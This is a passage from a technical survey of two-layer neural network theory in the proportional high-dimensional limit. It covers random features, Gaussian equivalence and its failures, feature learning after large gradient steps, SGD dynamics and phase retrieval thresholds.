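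If gradient descent instead trains only the first layer of this very wide network, and its initial output is zero, the same calculation gives D = 0.145 and a penalty 3.6 times as large. The error at n = 2d rises from 0.074 to 0.087. In this regime, training the first layer makes the network slightly worse than ridge regression.

Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues tested the prediction on a network of finite width. The teacher was a random network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each (the ReLU is max(z, 0)). Each example had 1,500 input variables, and the labels had noise of variance 0.1. The student had one hidden layer of 20,000 ReLU units. At every sample size, the neural tangent kernel and the matched linear model had nearly identical test errors, and the student's test error was close to theirs. The researchers attribute the small gaps to the finite width and to stopping after 150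 passes through the data. In a separate run with 10,000 hidden units, the student and the linear model had the same test error throughout training.

The size of the starting weights also matters. *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2020) trains only the first layer, with n, d and N growing in proportion. When the starting weights are large, they hardly move and the network acts as a kernel model. When they are very small, they move a long way relative to their starting size, but the network still ends with the error of unpenalised least squares on the raw inputs, including the peak at n = d. The second-layer weights are ±1/√N, so the first-layer weights can stay tiny, which keeps each hidden unit where the activation function is nearly linear. The theorem assumes a linear teacher and a smooth, increasing activation function. A linear teacher has no nonlinear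 structure to learn, so the result shows only that weights can move a long way relative to their starting size without the network learning nonlinear features.

### Random features and Gaussian equivalence

The random features model keeps a finite number of hidden units N and trains only the second layer. When N grows in proportion to n and d, the kernel argument no longer applies directly, because the features themselves are now a random sample. Theorists analyse this case with Gaussian equivalence. In the form that Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, give for the proportional limit, each hidden unit and the target become

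σ(wⱼ·x) → μ₀ + μ₁ wⱼ·x + ν gⱼ

f*(x) → c₀ + c₁ β·x + F* g,

where g and all the gⱼ are independent standard Gaussian variables and F*² is the linear error floor. The model on the right has the same training and test errors in the limit as the model on the left.

Independent noise can replace the nonlinear part of a hidden unit, even though x completely determines that part, because the weights are random. For two units with weight vectors of length one, wⱼ·w_k is typically about 1/√d in size. With the constant and linear terms removed, the leading term in the correlation between their nonlinear parts is of order (wⱼ·w_k)², or about 1/d. The nonlinear parts of different units are therefore nearly uncorrelated, as independent noise would be. This is the same argument as for kernel matrices, with the weight vectors in place of the inputs.

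The same reasoning applies to a unit and a single-index target. The quadratic part of the unit and the quadratic part of the target have a correlation of about (wⱼ·β)², or 1/d. The squares of these correlations sum to about N/d² over N units, which vanishes as d grows if N is proportional to d. No combination of the units can then predict the nonlinear part of the target, however many examples there are.

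For squared loss, the equivalent model gives the test error of a network with second-layer weights a almost at sight. Let b = μ₁(a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N) be the weights of its linear part. With the constant fitted correctly,

error = F*² + ‖c₁β − b‖² + ν²‖a‖².

The error cannot fall below F*². The last term is the noise that the network's nonlinearity adds to its predictions, and it has the form of a ridge penalty on a. When N is smaller than d, the error increases further because the linear part b must lie in the span of the N random weight vectors.

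With unlimited data, the network picks the a that minimises this expression. For the erf target and erf units, the minimum equals the error of the best ridge fit on N examples. The number of random features limits the fit in the same way as the number of examples does.

The term Gaussian equivalence covers several claims that need separate proofs. In the literature review of *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, Kanazawa (2026) distinguishes equivalence of eigenvalues, of training and test errors, and of the distributions of a few projections. He credits Mei and Montanari with the full error calculation for ridge regression on random features, and Hu and Lu with extending the equivalence to general convex losses. These results require the first-layer weights to be independent of the training data. A gradient step on the first layer breaks that independence, so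 the equivalent model has to change.

### The linear and nonlinear peaks

A random features model has two places where the fit can become unstable, and each produces a separate peak in the test error. D'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, found both peaks by varying the number of examples while holding the network fixed, using labels from a linear teacher with added noise.

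The test error has one peak at n = d, where least squares on the raw inputs also peaks, and another at n = N, where the number of examples equals the number of trained weights. The equivalent model explains both peaks because its feature matrix is the sum of a linear part, with rank at most d, and a noise part whose rank can reach N. At n = N, the smallest eigenvalues of the whole feature covariance reach zero, so a fit without a penalty diverges. At n = d, only the linear part has eigenvalues near zero, and the noise part raises them as a ridge penalty would.

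The closer the activation function is to linear, the larger the peak at n = d and the smaller the peak at n = N. D'Ascoli and colleagues measure this closeness by the ratio of μ₁² to the average of σ(z)², which is 0 for the absolute value, 0.5 for the ReLU, about 0.92 for tanh and 1 for a linear network. The ratio counts the constant μ₀ as nonlinear, so it overstates the ReLU's nonlinearity when the model has an intercept.

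The peak at n = d is clearly visible only with heavy noise. In the experiments that show it best, the noise variance is five times the signal variance. For a tanh network with many more hidden units than examples, the activation function acts like a ridge penalty of about 0.087 at n = d, while the best penalty would be 5. With the signal variance set to one, the ridge formula gives an estimation error of 3.5 at n = d/2, 6.4 at n = d and 3.8 at n = 2d. All three are higher than the error of 1 from predicting zero.

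The two peaks also have different causes. The peak at n = d comes only from fitting noise in the labels, so it disappears when the labels are linear and noiseless. With a nonlinear teacher and no label noise, a small peak should remain, because the nonlinear part of the target acts as noise for the linear fit. The peak at n = N comes partly from the random first-layer weights and remains without label noise. Averaging ten networks with different random weights, or adding a penalty, reduces the peak at n = N but hardly changes the one at n = d.

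D'Ascoli and colleagues saw the same pattern in fully trained networks with three layers of weights and 196 inputs, with the total number of weights in place of N. The peak at n = d appeared early in training and the other much later, because gradient descent takes longer to learn directions with small eigenvalues. A bump in a network's error near n = d therefore suggests that the network is fitting noise through the linear part of its function.

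### What more examples buy

The lowest test error that kernels and random features can reach falls, but slowly, when the number of examples n grows faster than d. Ghorbani and colleagues proved this for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and any kernel that gives the same value when both inputs are rotated together. If n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), the test error of every such kernel method is at least the size of what remains of the target after subtracting its best polynomial approximation of degree k. Kernel ridge regression reaches this error, even with a penalty so small that it nearly fits every training label.

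The rate follows from the number of polynomials of each degree. With 100 inputs, there are 100 independent linear functions but 171,600 of degree exactly three. A rotation-invariant kernel gives all the degree-three functions the same prior weight, so it has to estimate all of them even if the target contains only one. In the proportional limit, k = 1 and the error is at least the linear error floor.

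The table shows the lowest error of kernel regression on two of the single-index targets used earlier, computed from the polynomial parts of each function. The ranges of n leave out values close to an integer power of d.

| Number of examples | Highest degree learned | Error for erf(z) | Error for sign(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| between d and d² | 1 | 0.040 | 0.363 |
| between d² and d³ | 2 | 0.040 | 0.363 |
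| between d³ and d⁴ | 3 | 0.009 | 0.257 |
| between d⁵ and d⁶ | 5 | 0.002 | 0.210 |

Both functions are odd and have no quadratic part, so increasing the number of examples from d to d³ does not improve the predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues give a similar case, x₁³ − 3x₁, which has no linear or quadratic part. No kernel of this type predicts it better than a constant does until the number of examples is about d³, which is a billion for 1,000 inputs.

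When data are unlimited, the number of hidden units, N, limits the polynomial degree in the same way. A random features model with N between d and d² can fit only linear functions. The linearised first layer has Nd adjustable weights, so with the same N it can also fit quadratic functions. Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 100 inputs. Random features did no better than a constant on a quadratic target, and the linearised first layer did no better than a constant on a cubic one. With the same number of trained weights, the two models can fit polynomials of the same degree.

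### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

When n and N both grow like d², the network can learn the quadratic part of the target, and simply replacing the nonlinear parts of the features with Gaussian noise needs revision. Wen and colleagues studied this case in December 2025, keeping the linear and quadratic parts of the features and replacing only the higher-order parts with noise. The standard version of the theory also replaces the quadratic terms with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances.

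Treating the student's predictions as Gaussian fails for targets that depend on a few directions. For a single-index target with direction u, a student that has learned some of the target's quadratic part makes predictions that include a multiple of (u·x)² − 1. This term is skewed, with a long tail on one side, however large the input dimension d is. A random quadratic target instead spreads its coefficients over many pairs of input coordinates, and the sum of many small terms is close to Gaussian.

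Wen and colleagues compared two such targets with the same average and the same sizes of quadratic and cubic parts, so standard Gaussian equivalence predicts the same errors for both. They used 50 inputs, n = d²/2 and ReLU features. For the random polynomial, the predictions matched the simulations whatever the loss. For the single-index target, they matched only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared loss. They failed when the training loss was the hinge loss, a standard choice for yes-or-no labels, or when the test error was the share of wrong classifications.

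The Gaussian model gives the correct average squared loss because that average depends only on means and covariances, which the model matches. It can get the classification error wrong, because how often a prediction falls on the wrong side of zero depends on the full shape of the prediction's distribution.

The repair is to leave the important direction out of the replacement. Given u·x, the conditional model of Wen and colleagues writes the j-th feature as

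μ₀ + μ₁(wⱼ·u)(u·x) + μ₂(wⱼ·u)²·((u·x)² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian part,

where μ₂ measures the quadratic part of the activation function and the Gaussian part is independent of u·x. If the target depends on s directions, the model keeps s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian quadratic terms, and the rest remains Gaussian and so still allows exact calculation.

They proved that this model gives the correct training error in the limit and, under further conditions, the correct test error. The proofs assume a smooth convex loss and a polynomial activation function whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows. The simulations also used the ReLU, which the proofs do not cover. In one classification task with 30 inputs, the true boundary between the classes was a pair of parallel planes, and the conditional model described how well the student recovered that boundary. It also predicted how many features a network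 needs to fit every training label, a number the standard Gaussian model predicted incorrectly.

Most comparisons in this literature use squared error. For these, the older theory remains correct, and the relevant benchmark at this scale is the best quadratic function. Experiments that train on a classification loss or report accuracy need the conditional version once n approaches d².

### The data model and the fixed features

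Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues attribute the linear behavior of kernels and wide networks to the usual assumptions about the data, and do not conclude that these methods are useless. In their view, inputs of the form Σ^(1/2)z spread over the whole d-dimensional space, where a number of examples proportional to d is too small to learn anything but a linear function. Nonlinear methods often outperform linear ones on real data, so real data must be different.

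They support this with a counterexample. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in 2,000 dimensions, each confined to its own random 200-dimensional subspace, and the target comes from a Gaussian process as before. Kernel regression then comes close to the optimal error, and the linear model does clearly worse. El Karoui had raised the same concern in 2010, warning that standard random-matrix models produce inputs that lie near a sphere and are almost orthogonal to each other, and that real datasets may not have this geometry. A separate theory covers inputs with hidden low-dimensional structure.

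The counterexample shows that the data model is enough to produce the equivalence, and that changing the data model can remove it. But the equivalence also depends on the method, even for the kind of data the critics have in mind. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a target σ(w*·x) with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They cite a proof that gradient descent on a single hidden unit with activation function σ reaches an error of order (d log d)/n once the number of examples n exceeds a constant times d log d. On the same examples, the error of every rotation-invariant kernel method stays above zero for any n that grows as a fixed power of d, unless σ is a polynomial of low degree.

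For 100 inputs, d log d is about 460, while a kernel needs on the order of 171,600 examples to learn even the cubic part of such a target. The single unit has the advantage of using the target's own activation function, but the random erf network described above also shares its teacher's activation function and only matches ridge regression. The single unit does better because gradient descent can turn its weight vector towards w*, while the random network's directions are fixed before training.

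## Networks after one step of training

A random features model cannot get below the linear error floor because its first layer does not depend on the labels. The simplest way to introduce that dependence is to train the first layer for one gradient step. Ba and colleagues analysed this case in 2022, and much of the later work on trained networks in the proportional limit builds on their setup.

The network is f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x). The weight vectors wⱼ start out Gaussian with length close to one, and the second-layer weights aⱼ start out Gaussian with variance 1/N, so the initial output is almost zero. Training begins with one gradient step of size η on the first layer, using half the squared loss over n examples, while the second layer stays fixed. Ridge regression then fits the second layer to n fresh examples while the first layer stays fixed. Using fresh examples keeps the new first-layer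 weights independent of the data in the ridge fit, which makes the calculation much easier. Training uses 2n examples in total, so the fair linear benchmark is a ridge fit on all 2n.

### Why the gradient is nearly rank one

In the scaling of Ba and colleagues, the gradient step changes the weight vector of unit j by

ηaⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The initial output f(xᵢ) is negligible. The slope σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) differs from unit to unit, but for Gaussian inputs its average is μ₁, the coefficient of the linear part of σ. Putting the average in its place gives

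wⱼ → wⱼ + ημ₁aⱼ β̂, where β̂ = Xᵀy/n.

Every unit therefore moves along the same vector β̂, and aⱼ determines how far it moves and whether forwards or backwards. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one. The fluctuations of σ′ around its average push different units in different directions, so they do not add up. Ba and colleagues prove that what they contribute to the gradient is smaller than the gradient itself by a factor of at most about log²n/√n, measured by the largest singular value. (The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors along its principal directions.)

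The vector β̂ is a crude linear regression estimate. It points the same way as a ridge fit with an enormous penalty, and its average is c₁β, the linear part of the target. Sampling noise lengthens it and turns it away from β. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the squared cosine of the angle between β̂ and β as

c₁² / (c₁² + (d/n) · average of y²).

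For the target erf(β·x) without label noise, this is 0.48 at n = d, 0.82 at n = 5d and 0.90 at n = 10d. The nonlinear part of the target enters only through the average of y², where it acts as noise. If the target has no linear part, β̂ is only noise and the step is useless.

### The spike and its threshold

Before the step, the singular values of the first-layer weight matrix fill an interval whose upper end is 1 + √(N/d). The step adds a rank-one matrix of size θ = ημ₁‖β̂‖. Ba and colleagues show that this matrix becomes visible only if θ is larger than (N/d)^(1/4). Above that threshold, one singular value separates from the rest, which researchers call a spike, and the matching singular vector has a squared cosine with β of

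cos²(β̂, β) · (1 − (N/d + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1))).

Below the threshold, the largest singular value does not change, and its singular vector carries no information about β. The other singular values do not change on either side of the threshold.

For an erf student and an erf target with n = 5d and N = 2d, the spike appears at a step size of about 2.5. At η = 5, the largest singular value is 2.98 and the others are at most 2.41. The squared cosine between the top singular vector and β is then 0.65, lower than the 0.82 for β̂ because the random starting weights add noise to the direction. In simulations with 2,048 inputs, the measured alignment of a tanh network closely followed the formula.

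A spike is not evidence of nonlinear learning, since the deep linear networks of Bhandarkar and Hanin also develop one after a single step.

### Steps of constant size stay above the floor

The weights aⱼ are about 1/√N in size. If η stays constant as the network grows, each unit moves by about 1/√N, which is tiny compared with its starting length of one. The largest singular value can still change because all the units move along the same line.

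Gaussian equivalence still holds after such a step. Ba and colleagues prove this for odd activation functions and any fixed number of steps, as long as the ridge fit uses fresh data. The weight vectors of different units remain nearly orthogonal, which the equivalence requires. The error formula for random features therefore still applies with the new weight vectors, and the network's error cannot fall below the linear error floor.

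The step does reduce the rest of the error, which comes from the mismatch between the linear parts and from the noise that the activation function adds. A random first layer can produce the linear part c₁β only by combining many unrelated weight vectors. This takes large second-layer weights, which raise the noise. After the step, every weight vector contains some of β̂, so smaller second-layer weights are enough. For an erf student and target with N = 2d and unlimited data in both stages, the equivalent model gives these errors.

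| Step size η | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0 (random features) | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.044 |
| Linear error floor | 0.040 |

In this example, the spike appears only at η = 2.8, so the network improves even when no spike is visible. Ba and colleagues prove that a step of constant size lowers the error for every ratio of n, d and N if the activation function and the target both have a linear part. The gain vanishes when N is much larger than d, because a very wide random layer can already express the linear part with small second-layer weights.

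The theory was tested in simulations with d = 512, averaged over 50 runs. The measured errors of a tanh student matched the predictions for two targets, ReLU and SoftPlus (a smooth version of ReLU). The predictions also held early in training when a ReLU student learned a tanh target over 50 small steps.

The theory's predictions failed in a longer run with a ReLU student and a ReLU target, where the measured error eventually fell below the predicted error. Ba and colleagues tracked the student's correlation with the linear and nonlinear parts of the target. The correlation with the linear part rose first, and the correlation with the nonlinear part began to rise after about 30 steps, around the time the predictions became too pessimistic. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds the number of steps fixed while the network grows. In a network of fixed size, many small steps eventually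 add up to a large one.

### Steps that grow like √N can go below it

If the learning rate η grows in proportion to √N, each unit's weight vector moves a distance comparable to its starting length. This is the largest useful scale, since with larger steps the gradient update becomes much larger than the starting weights and the inputs to the activation function grow without limit as N increases.

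Suppose n is much larger than d, so that β̂ points almost exactly along β, and write z = β·x. After the step, unit j computes approximately σ(κⱼz + wⱼ·x), where κⱼ = ημ₁aⱼ‖β̂‖ is now of order one. For a given input, the term wⱼ·x varies across units like a standard Gaussian variable ξ. Averaging many units with similar values of κ therefore produces the function

average over ξ of σ(κz + ξ),

which is a nonlinear function of z. Gaussian equivalence no longer holds, because the units now share a direction and are far from orthogonal.

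Ba and colleagues measure how well such an average can match a target g(β·x) by

τ* = minimum over κ of the average over z of (g(z) − average over ξ of σ(κz + ξ))².

For an erf student and target, the average over ξ is erf(κz/√3). Choosing κ = √3 reproduces the target exactly, so τ* = 0.

They then prove a bound on the error of the whole procedure. If the activation function is bounded, n/d is large enough and the ridge penalty lies in a suitable range, then

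error ≤ 10τ* + C(√(τ*·d/n) + d/n)

for some constant C. Whenever the linear error floor is larger than 10τ*, the network beats every linear model and every rotation-invariant kernel once n/d is large enough. In the erf case the bound is a constant times d/n, so the error goes to zero, while no linear model can get below 0.040. Ba and colleagues also prove that a tanh student of a tanh target gets below its floor.

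The bound does not determine how many examples are enough, because C is not given a value. The proof also relies on units that can be rare. When η is exactly √N, a unit in the erf network reaches κ = √3 only if its second-layer weight is about four standard deviations from zero, which happens for about one unit in 20,000. A network with 2,000 units will probably have none, so ridge regression must combine units that moved less.

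Ba and colleagues simulated the erf pair with d = 1,024, N = 2d and label noise of standard deviation 0.1, using step sizes N^α with α from 0 to 1/2. Larger steps gave lower errors, and the largest took the network's error below the floor.

The result depends on the pairing of student and target. When both are SoftPlus, τ* is about 0.03, and in the same kind of simulation the error stayed clearly above zero even with the largest steps. Ba and colleagues conclude that learning good features usually takes more than one step, even for a single-index target. Their proof does not cover the common case in which both layers learn from the same examples.

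### The spiked random features model

An upper bound can show that a network beats linear regression, but not by how much. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, derived formulas for the error itself. They replace the trained network by a spiked random features model, in which each first-layer weight vector is a random vector plus a shared one:

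wⱼ + r v.

Here v has length one, and r is the strength of the spike. In the basic version, all second-layer weights start equal, so every unit moves the same distance.

The model's other two parameters are the cosine between v and β, which follows the formula for β̂ above, and the variance of the random part. This variance is somewhat larger than before the step because the fluctuations of σ′ are no longer negligible at this step size. The step size, the activation function, the target and the ratios of n, d and N determine all three parameters.

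To calculate the error, Cui and colleagues use conditional Gaussian equivalence. Let t = v·x be the projection of the input on the spike. For a given t, they replace the output of unit j with

μ₀(t) + μ₁(t) wⱼ·x + μ₂(t) gⱼ,

where gⱼ is independent Gaussian noise. In ordinary Gaussian equivalence the three coefficients are constants. Here they are the coefficients of the shifted activation function σ(rt + ·), so they change with t. The network can therefore learn nonlinear functions along v, but in the other directions it can learn only linear functions, whose slope may depend on t. Wen and colleagues later used the same idea for untrained features when n grows like d².

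Cui and colleagues derived the test error of this model with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous but is often exact. Their predictions agreed closely with simulations of real two-layer tanh networks with 2,000 inputs. They tested two targets, tanh(β·x), with a linear error floor of 0.027, and sin(β·x), with a floor of 0.064. The network's error stayed above the floor when the first layer was untrained. It fell below the floor after one large training step, and fell further when the step used more examples.

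The effect is visible in the function the network computes along β. In a tanh network with d = N = 2,000 and 4,000 examples for the second layer, this function was a straight line when the first layer was untrained, and it closely followed the tanh curve after a first-layer step on 5,000 examples.

More data in the first stage does not remove all of the error. Even if v points exactly along β, a network whose second-layer weights start equal can fit only combinations of two functions of t, μ₀(t) and tμ₁(t). The error is at least the squared distance from the target to the nearest such combination. The step size changes both functions through r, so tuning it can help. For an erf student and target, r = √3 makes μ₀ identical to the target. If the starting second-layer weights take several values, the units move different distances and the network has more functions to combine, usually two for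 each value.

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, proved the formulas of Cui and colleagues when the first batch grows slightly faster than d. They also found that when the first batch is proportional to d, the fluctuations of σ′ leave a pattern in the weights, which the spiked model misses because it treats these fluctuations as the same in all directions. The formulas are then approximate, though close in the simulations.

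### Step sizes between the two regimes

Papers in this area define the step size differently, so the same step size can produce different changes in the weights. For the same change, the step size of Cui and colleagues is √N times that of Ba and colleagues. A constant step in Ba and colleagues' 2022 paper therefore corresponds to one that grows like √d in Cui and colleagues' paper, and a step of order √N corresponds to one of order d. A reliable way to compare two papers is to calculate how far one unit's weight vector moves relative to its starting length.

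Moniri and colleagues use the same convention as Ba and colleagues and study step sizes η = n^α with α between 0 and 1/2. Expanding a unit's output after the step, σ(wⱼ·x + ημ₁aⱼβ̂·x), in powers of the shift gives a term of degree k proportional to (ηaⱼ)ᵏ(β̂·x)ᵏ. In a table of outputs for n examples and N units, this term is a rank-one matrix with a singular value of about √n · ηᵏN^((1−k)/2). The random part of the table has singular values of order √n, so the term appears as a spike when ηᵏ is larger than N^((k−1)/2), which means α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k).

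| Exponent α | Number of spikes | Highest power of β̂·x | Step size at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 5.6 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 5.6 to 10 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | 3 | 10 to 13 |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 4 | 4 | 13 to 16 |

In the limit, the test error is constant within each range of α and drops at the boundaries if the activation function and the target both contain the relevant power. With α below 1/4, the network still learns only the linear part of the target. When an erf network learns an erf target, there is no quadratic part to learn, so by this count the first nonlinear gain comes at α = 1/3.

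Poor alignment between β̂ and β reduces the later gains more than the first one. Moniri and colleagues find that the improvement from the quadratic part is proportional to the fourth power of the cosine between β̂ and β, so a squared cosine of 0.5 gives only a quarter of the improvement from perfect alignment.

Moniri and colleagues checked the quadratic step by comparing two targets, z plus random noise of variance 1 and z + (z² − 1)/√2 without noise. The two have the same linear part and the same total variance, so they produce equally good estimates β̂. With 1,000 examples in each stage, 500 hidden units and 300 inputs, the errors on the two targets fell together for α up to 1/4, then separated as the network began to learn the quadratic part of the second target. The boundaries are close together at this size, as the table shows, and they note that convergence to the limit can be slow.

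### One direction per step

The targets so far depend on one direction of the input. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, considered targets that depend on several directions, and proved that when n is proportional to d, the first layer can learn only one of them in a single step. Because the gradient is rank-one, all units move along β̂, which estimates the direction of the target's linear part. The linear part has only one direction, even when the target depends on several. Learning several directions in one step takes at least on the order of d² examples.

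Learning one direction can help a network fit parts of the target that depend on other directions. Dandi and colleagues compare the targets x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are coordinates of the input. The best linear fit to either target is x₁, with an error of 1, and in both cases the network learns only the direction of x₁ from the first step. In simulations with 256 inputs, the error on the first target fell far below that of random features, while the error on the second did not improve.

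Conditional Gaussian equivalence explains why the network can fit x₁x₂ but not x₂x₃, where x₁ is the input's component along the learned direction. For a fixed x₁, x₁x₂ is a linear function of x₂ with slope x₁, and the network can fit linear functions whose slope depends on x₁. The product x₂x₃ is still nonlinear when x₁ is fixed, so it acts as noise.

The first target also shows why the width has to grow with d. Dandi and colleagues prove that a network with a fixed number of hidden units can fit only functions of the directions it has learned. The best function of x₁ alone leaves x₁x₂ unexplained, so the error on x₁ + x₁x₂ cannot go below 1, however much data the second layer is trained on.

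With more steps, each on a fresh batch of size proportional to d, the network can learn a new direction if the target has a linear part in that direction once the values along the learned directions are fixed. After learning x₁, the network can therefore learn x₂ from a term x₁x₂ in the second step. For the target x₁ + x₂x₃, however, it never learns x₂ or x₃ in a finite number of such steps.

### Two steps

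Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out the second step for networks whose width is proportional to d. Their targets are sums of functions of single directions, with polynomial activation functions. The first step gives every unit a component along β̂, so the slopes σ′ in the second gradient depend on β̂·x. Expanding them in powers gives a series of new directions,

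β̂ₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(β̂·xᵢ)ᵏxᵢ, for k = 1, 2, …

If the two step sizes are N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the number of these that appear as spikes is α₂/(1/2 − α₁) rounded down, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation function. For example, there are two when α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4. If α₁ + α₂ is less than 1/2, there are none, and a second step on the same batch has the same effect as making the first one larger, which is why several small steps gain so little over one.

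The directions learned in the second step also depend on whether it reuses the first step's examples. With fresh examples, the new directions overlap only with target directions that have a linear part. With the same examples, they can also overlap with directions that have none. This is because the first step used the labels, so the prediction β̂·xᵢ depends partly on yᵢ. Multiplying yᵢ by powers of this prediction is like training on a nonlinear transformation of the labels, which may have a linear part in those directions.

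Moniri and Hassani confirmed this with the target z³ − 3z, using 40,000 examples, 14,000 inputs and 20,000 hidden units. The second singular vector of the weights aligned with the target direction after two steps on the same batch, but not when each step used a fresh batch. Their theorems describe the first-layer weights, not the test error, so they do not establish how far the network gets below the floor.

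### Longer training

Analyzing training one step at a time becomes unwieldy after two or three steps, so recent papers use other tools. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the number of hidden units fixed while n and d grow in proportion, and finds a threshold in n/d for a class of two-layer networks. Gradient descent first learns the directions along which the gradient is large. The gradient then shrinks, and further progress depends on directions in which the training loss curves downwards. At the threshold, the curvature of the loss at the end of the first phase changes. The paper uses this threshold to explain grokking, in which a network's test error drops long after it has fitted the training data.

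*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies student and teacher networks whose widths are proportional to d and whose hidden units square their inputs. The output of such a network depends on the input only through the products of pairs of input coordinates. The analysis replaces the matrix of these products with a Gaussian random matrix that has the same mean and covariance, and follows training under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Theoretical arguments and numerical experiments support the equivalence of the two models along the whole training path. Earlier work had supported it for the final error.

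*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, November 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at proportional width. Both layers learn at the same time, each step uses one fresh example, and the number of steps is proportional to d. The target depends on a few directions, and the paper splits each first-layer weight vector into a part within those directions and a part orthogonal to them. Earlier analyses concentrated on the first part or summarised the second by a few numbers.

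Each unit's orthogonal part contains no information about the target, but over many steps SGD makes these parts correlated across units. When the network makes an error on an example, SGD moves every unit along the same input vector, by an amount that depends on the error and on the unit's second-layer weight. The input's orthogonal part is random but the same for every unit. The resulting correlations produce spikes in the matrix of inner products between the units' orthogonal parts. These spikes lie outside the target's directions, unlike the useful one created by a single large step, and they raise the test error because noise that the units share does not average out when the second layer sums the units' outputs.

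Demir and Doğan measured the effect in a ReLU network learning a tanh target, with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 2,000 training examples. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix was 63, while the eigenvalues at the start of training went up to 4. Divided by the number of hidden units, this largest eigenvalue was 5.5 per cent of the average squared length of the orthogonal parts, but 40 per cent of that of the parts along the target's direction. Halving the size of the network and the input roughly halved the eigenvalue, so its value per hidden unit stayed about the same.

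Another experiment, again with a ReLU student and a tanh target, compared four ways of training with 300 inputs, 300 hidden units and 6,000 steps. SGD trained the second layer in each case. One large step on the first layer, estimated from 1,000 examples, lowered the error sharply at the beginning. SGD on both layers improved more slowly but reached a lower final error. Random features had the highest final error of these three.

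The best result came from a version of SGD that froze the directions of the orthogonal parts at their starting values and trained the rest. This is consistent with the spikes doing harm, but freezing also stopped the orthogonal parts from growing longer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the spikes. The method requires knowing the target's direction, so it can help diagnose SGD but cannot replace it on real data.

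Demir and Doğan then simplified the frozen version further. They fixed the lengths of the orthogonal parts and forced each unit's component along the target's direction to be proportional to its second-layer weight, a pattern that SGD produces by itself early in training. This left 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300, and the test error hardly changed. Their theorems assume smooth activation functions with bounded derivatives, so they do not cover the ReLU networks in these simulations.

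## Targets that depend on a few directions of the input

The first gradient step moves a network's weights along an estimate of the target's linear part. Some very simple targets, such as z² with z = β·x, have no linear part, so that step learns nothing about them, and linear regression learns nothing from any number of examples. They are a clean test of nonlinear learning, because a network that predicts them better than a constant does must have found some of the direction β without help from a linear fit.

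### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval means recovering a vector from the sizes of its projections when their signs or phases are unknown. It arises in X-ray crystallography and optics, where detectors record a wave's intensity but not its phase. In the real-valued version, the label is (β·x)² or |β·x|. These carry the same information about β, since each determines the other.

The linear error floor of z², like that of z² − 1, is its full variance, 2. For |z| the floor is 0.363. Fitting weights to the inputs only adds error for these targets. The least-squares formula gives a total error of 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5 for z² at n = 5d. A well-tuned ridge fit uses an infinite penalty, so it predicts a constant.

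Suppose a student has found a direction whose cosine with β is ρ, and let u be the projection of x onto that direction. The best prediction of z² from u is 1 + ρ²(u² − 1), and its error is 2(1 − ρ⁴). This is lower than the error of every linear model whenever ρ is nonzero, but the gain is small when ρ is small. The error is 1.875 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.69 when ρ = 0.9.

### How many examples detection takes

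Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, proved that when the noise is vanishingly small, no method can produce an estimate that correlates with β if n is below d/2, but a simple method can if n is above d/2. Below the threshold, the Bayes-optimal prediction is a constant, so no network can be expected to beat it.

That method computes the leading eigenvector of the matrix

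(1/n) Σ T(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where T is a function applied to the labels. On average this matrix is a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of ββᵀ, and the second multiple is the average of T(y)(z² − 1). So β has its own eigenvalue. With limited data the other eigenvalues spread out, as they do for a sample covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue of β separates from them only when n/d is large enough.

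The threshold depends on T. Early versions used T(y) = y, which gives the most weight to the largest labels. For complex-valued signals, Mondelli and Montanari found that the best function near the threshold is 1 − 1/y, which is strongly negative for small labels. Small labels are informative because an input with a label near zero is almost orthogonal to β, which rules out directions close to that input. In a test on a digital photograph, their method gave a good estimate at n = 4d, while an earlier method that discarded large labels needed n = 12d for similar results.

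With the best T, and for any target that is symmetric in z, the threshold is

n/d = 1 / average over y of (average of z² − 1 given y)².

For y = z², the inner average is z² − 1 itself. Its mean square is 2, so the threshold is 1/2. Labels that contain less information about z² have higher thresholds. For example, the label sign(|z| − 0.6745) is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the rest. Its inner average is 0.857 or −0.857, so the threshold is 1.36.

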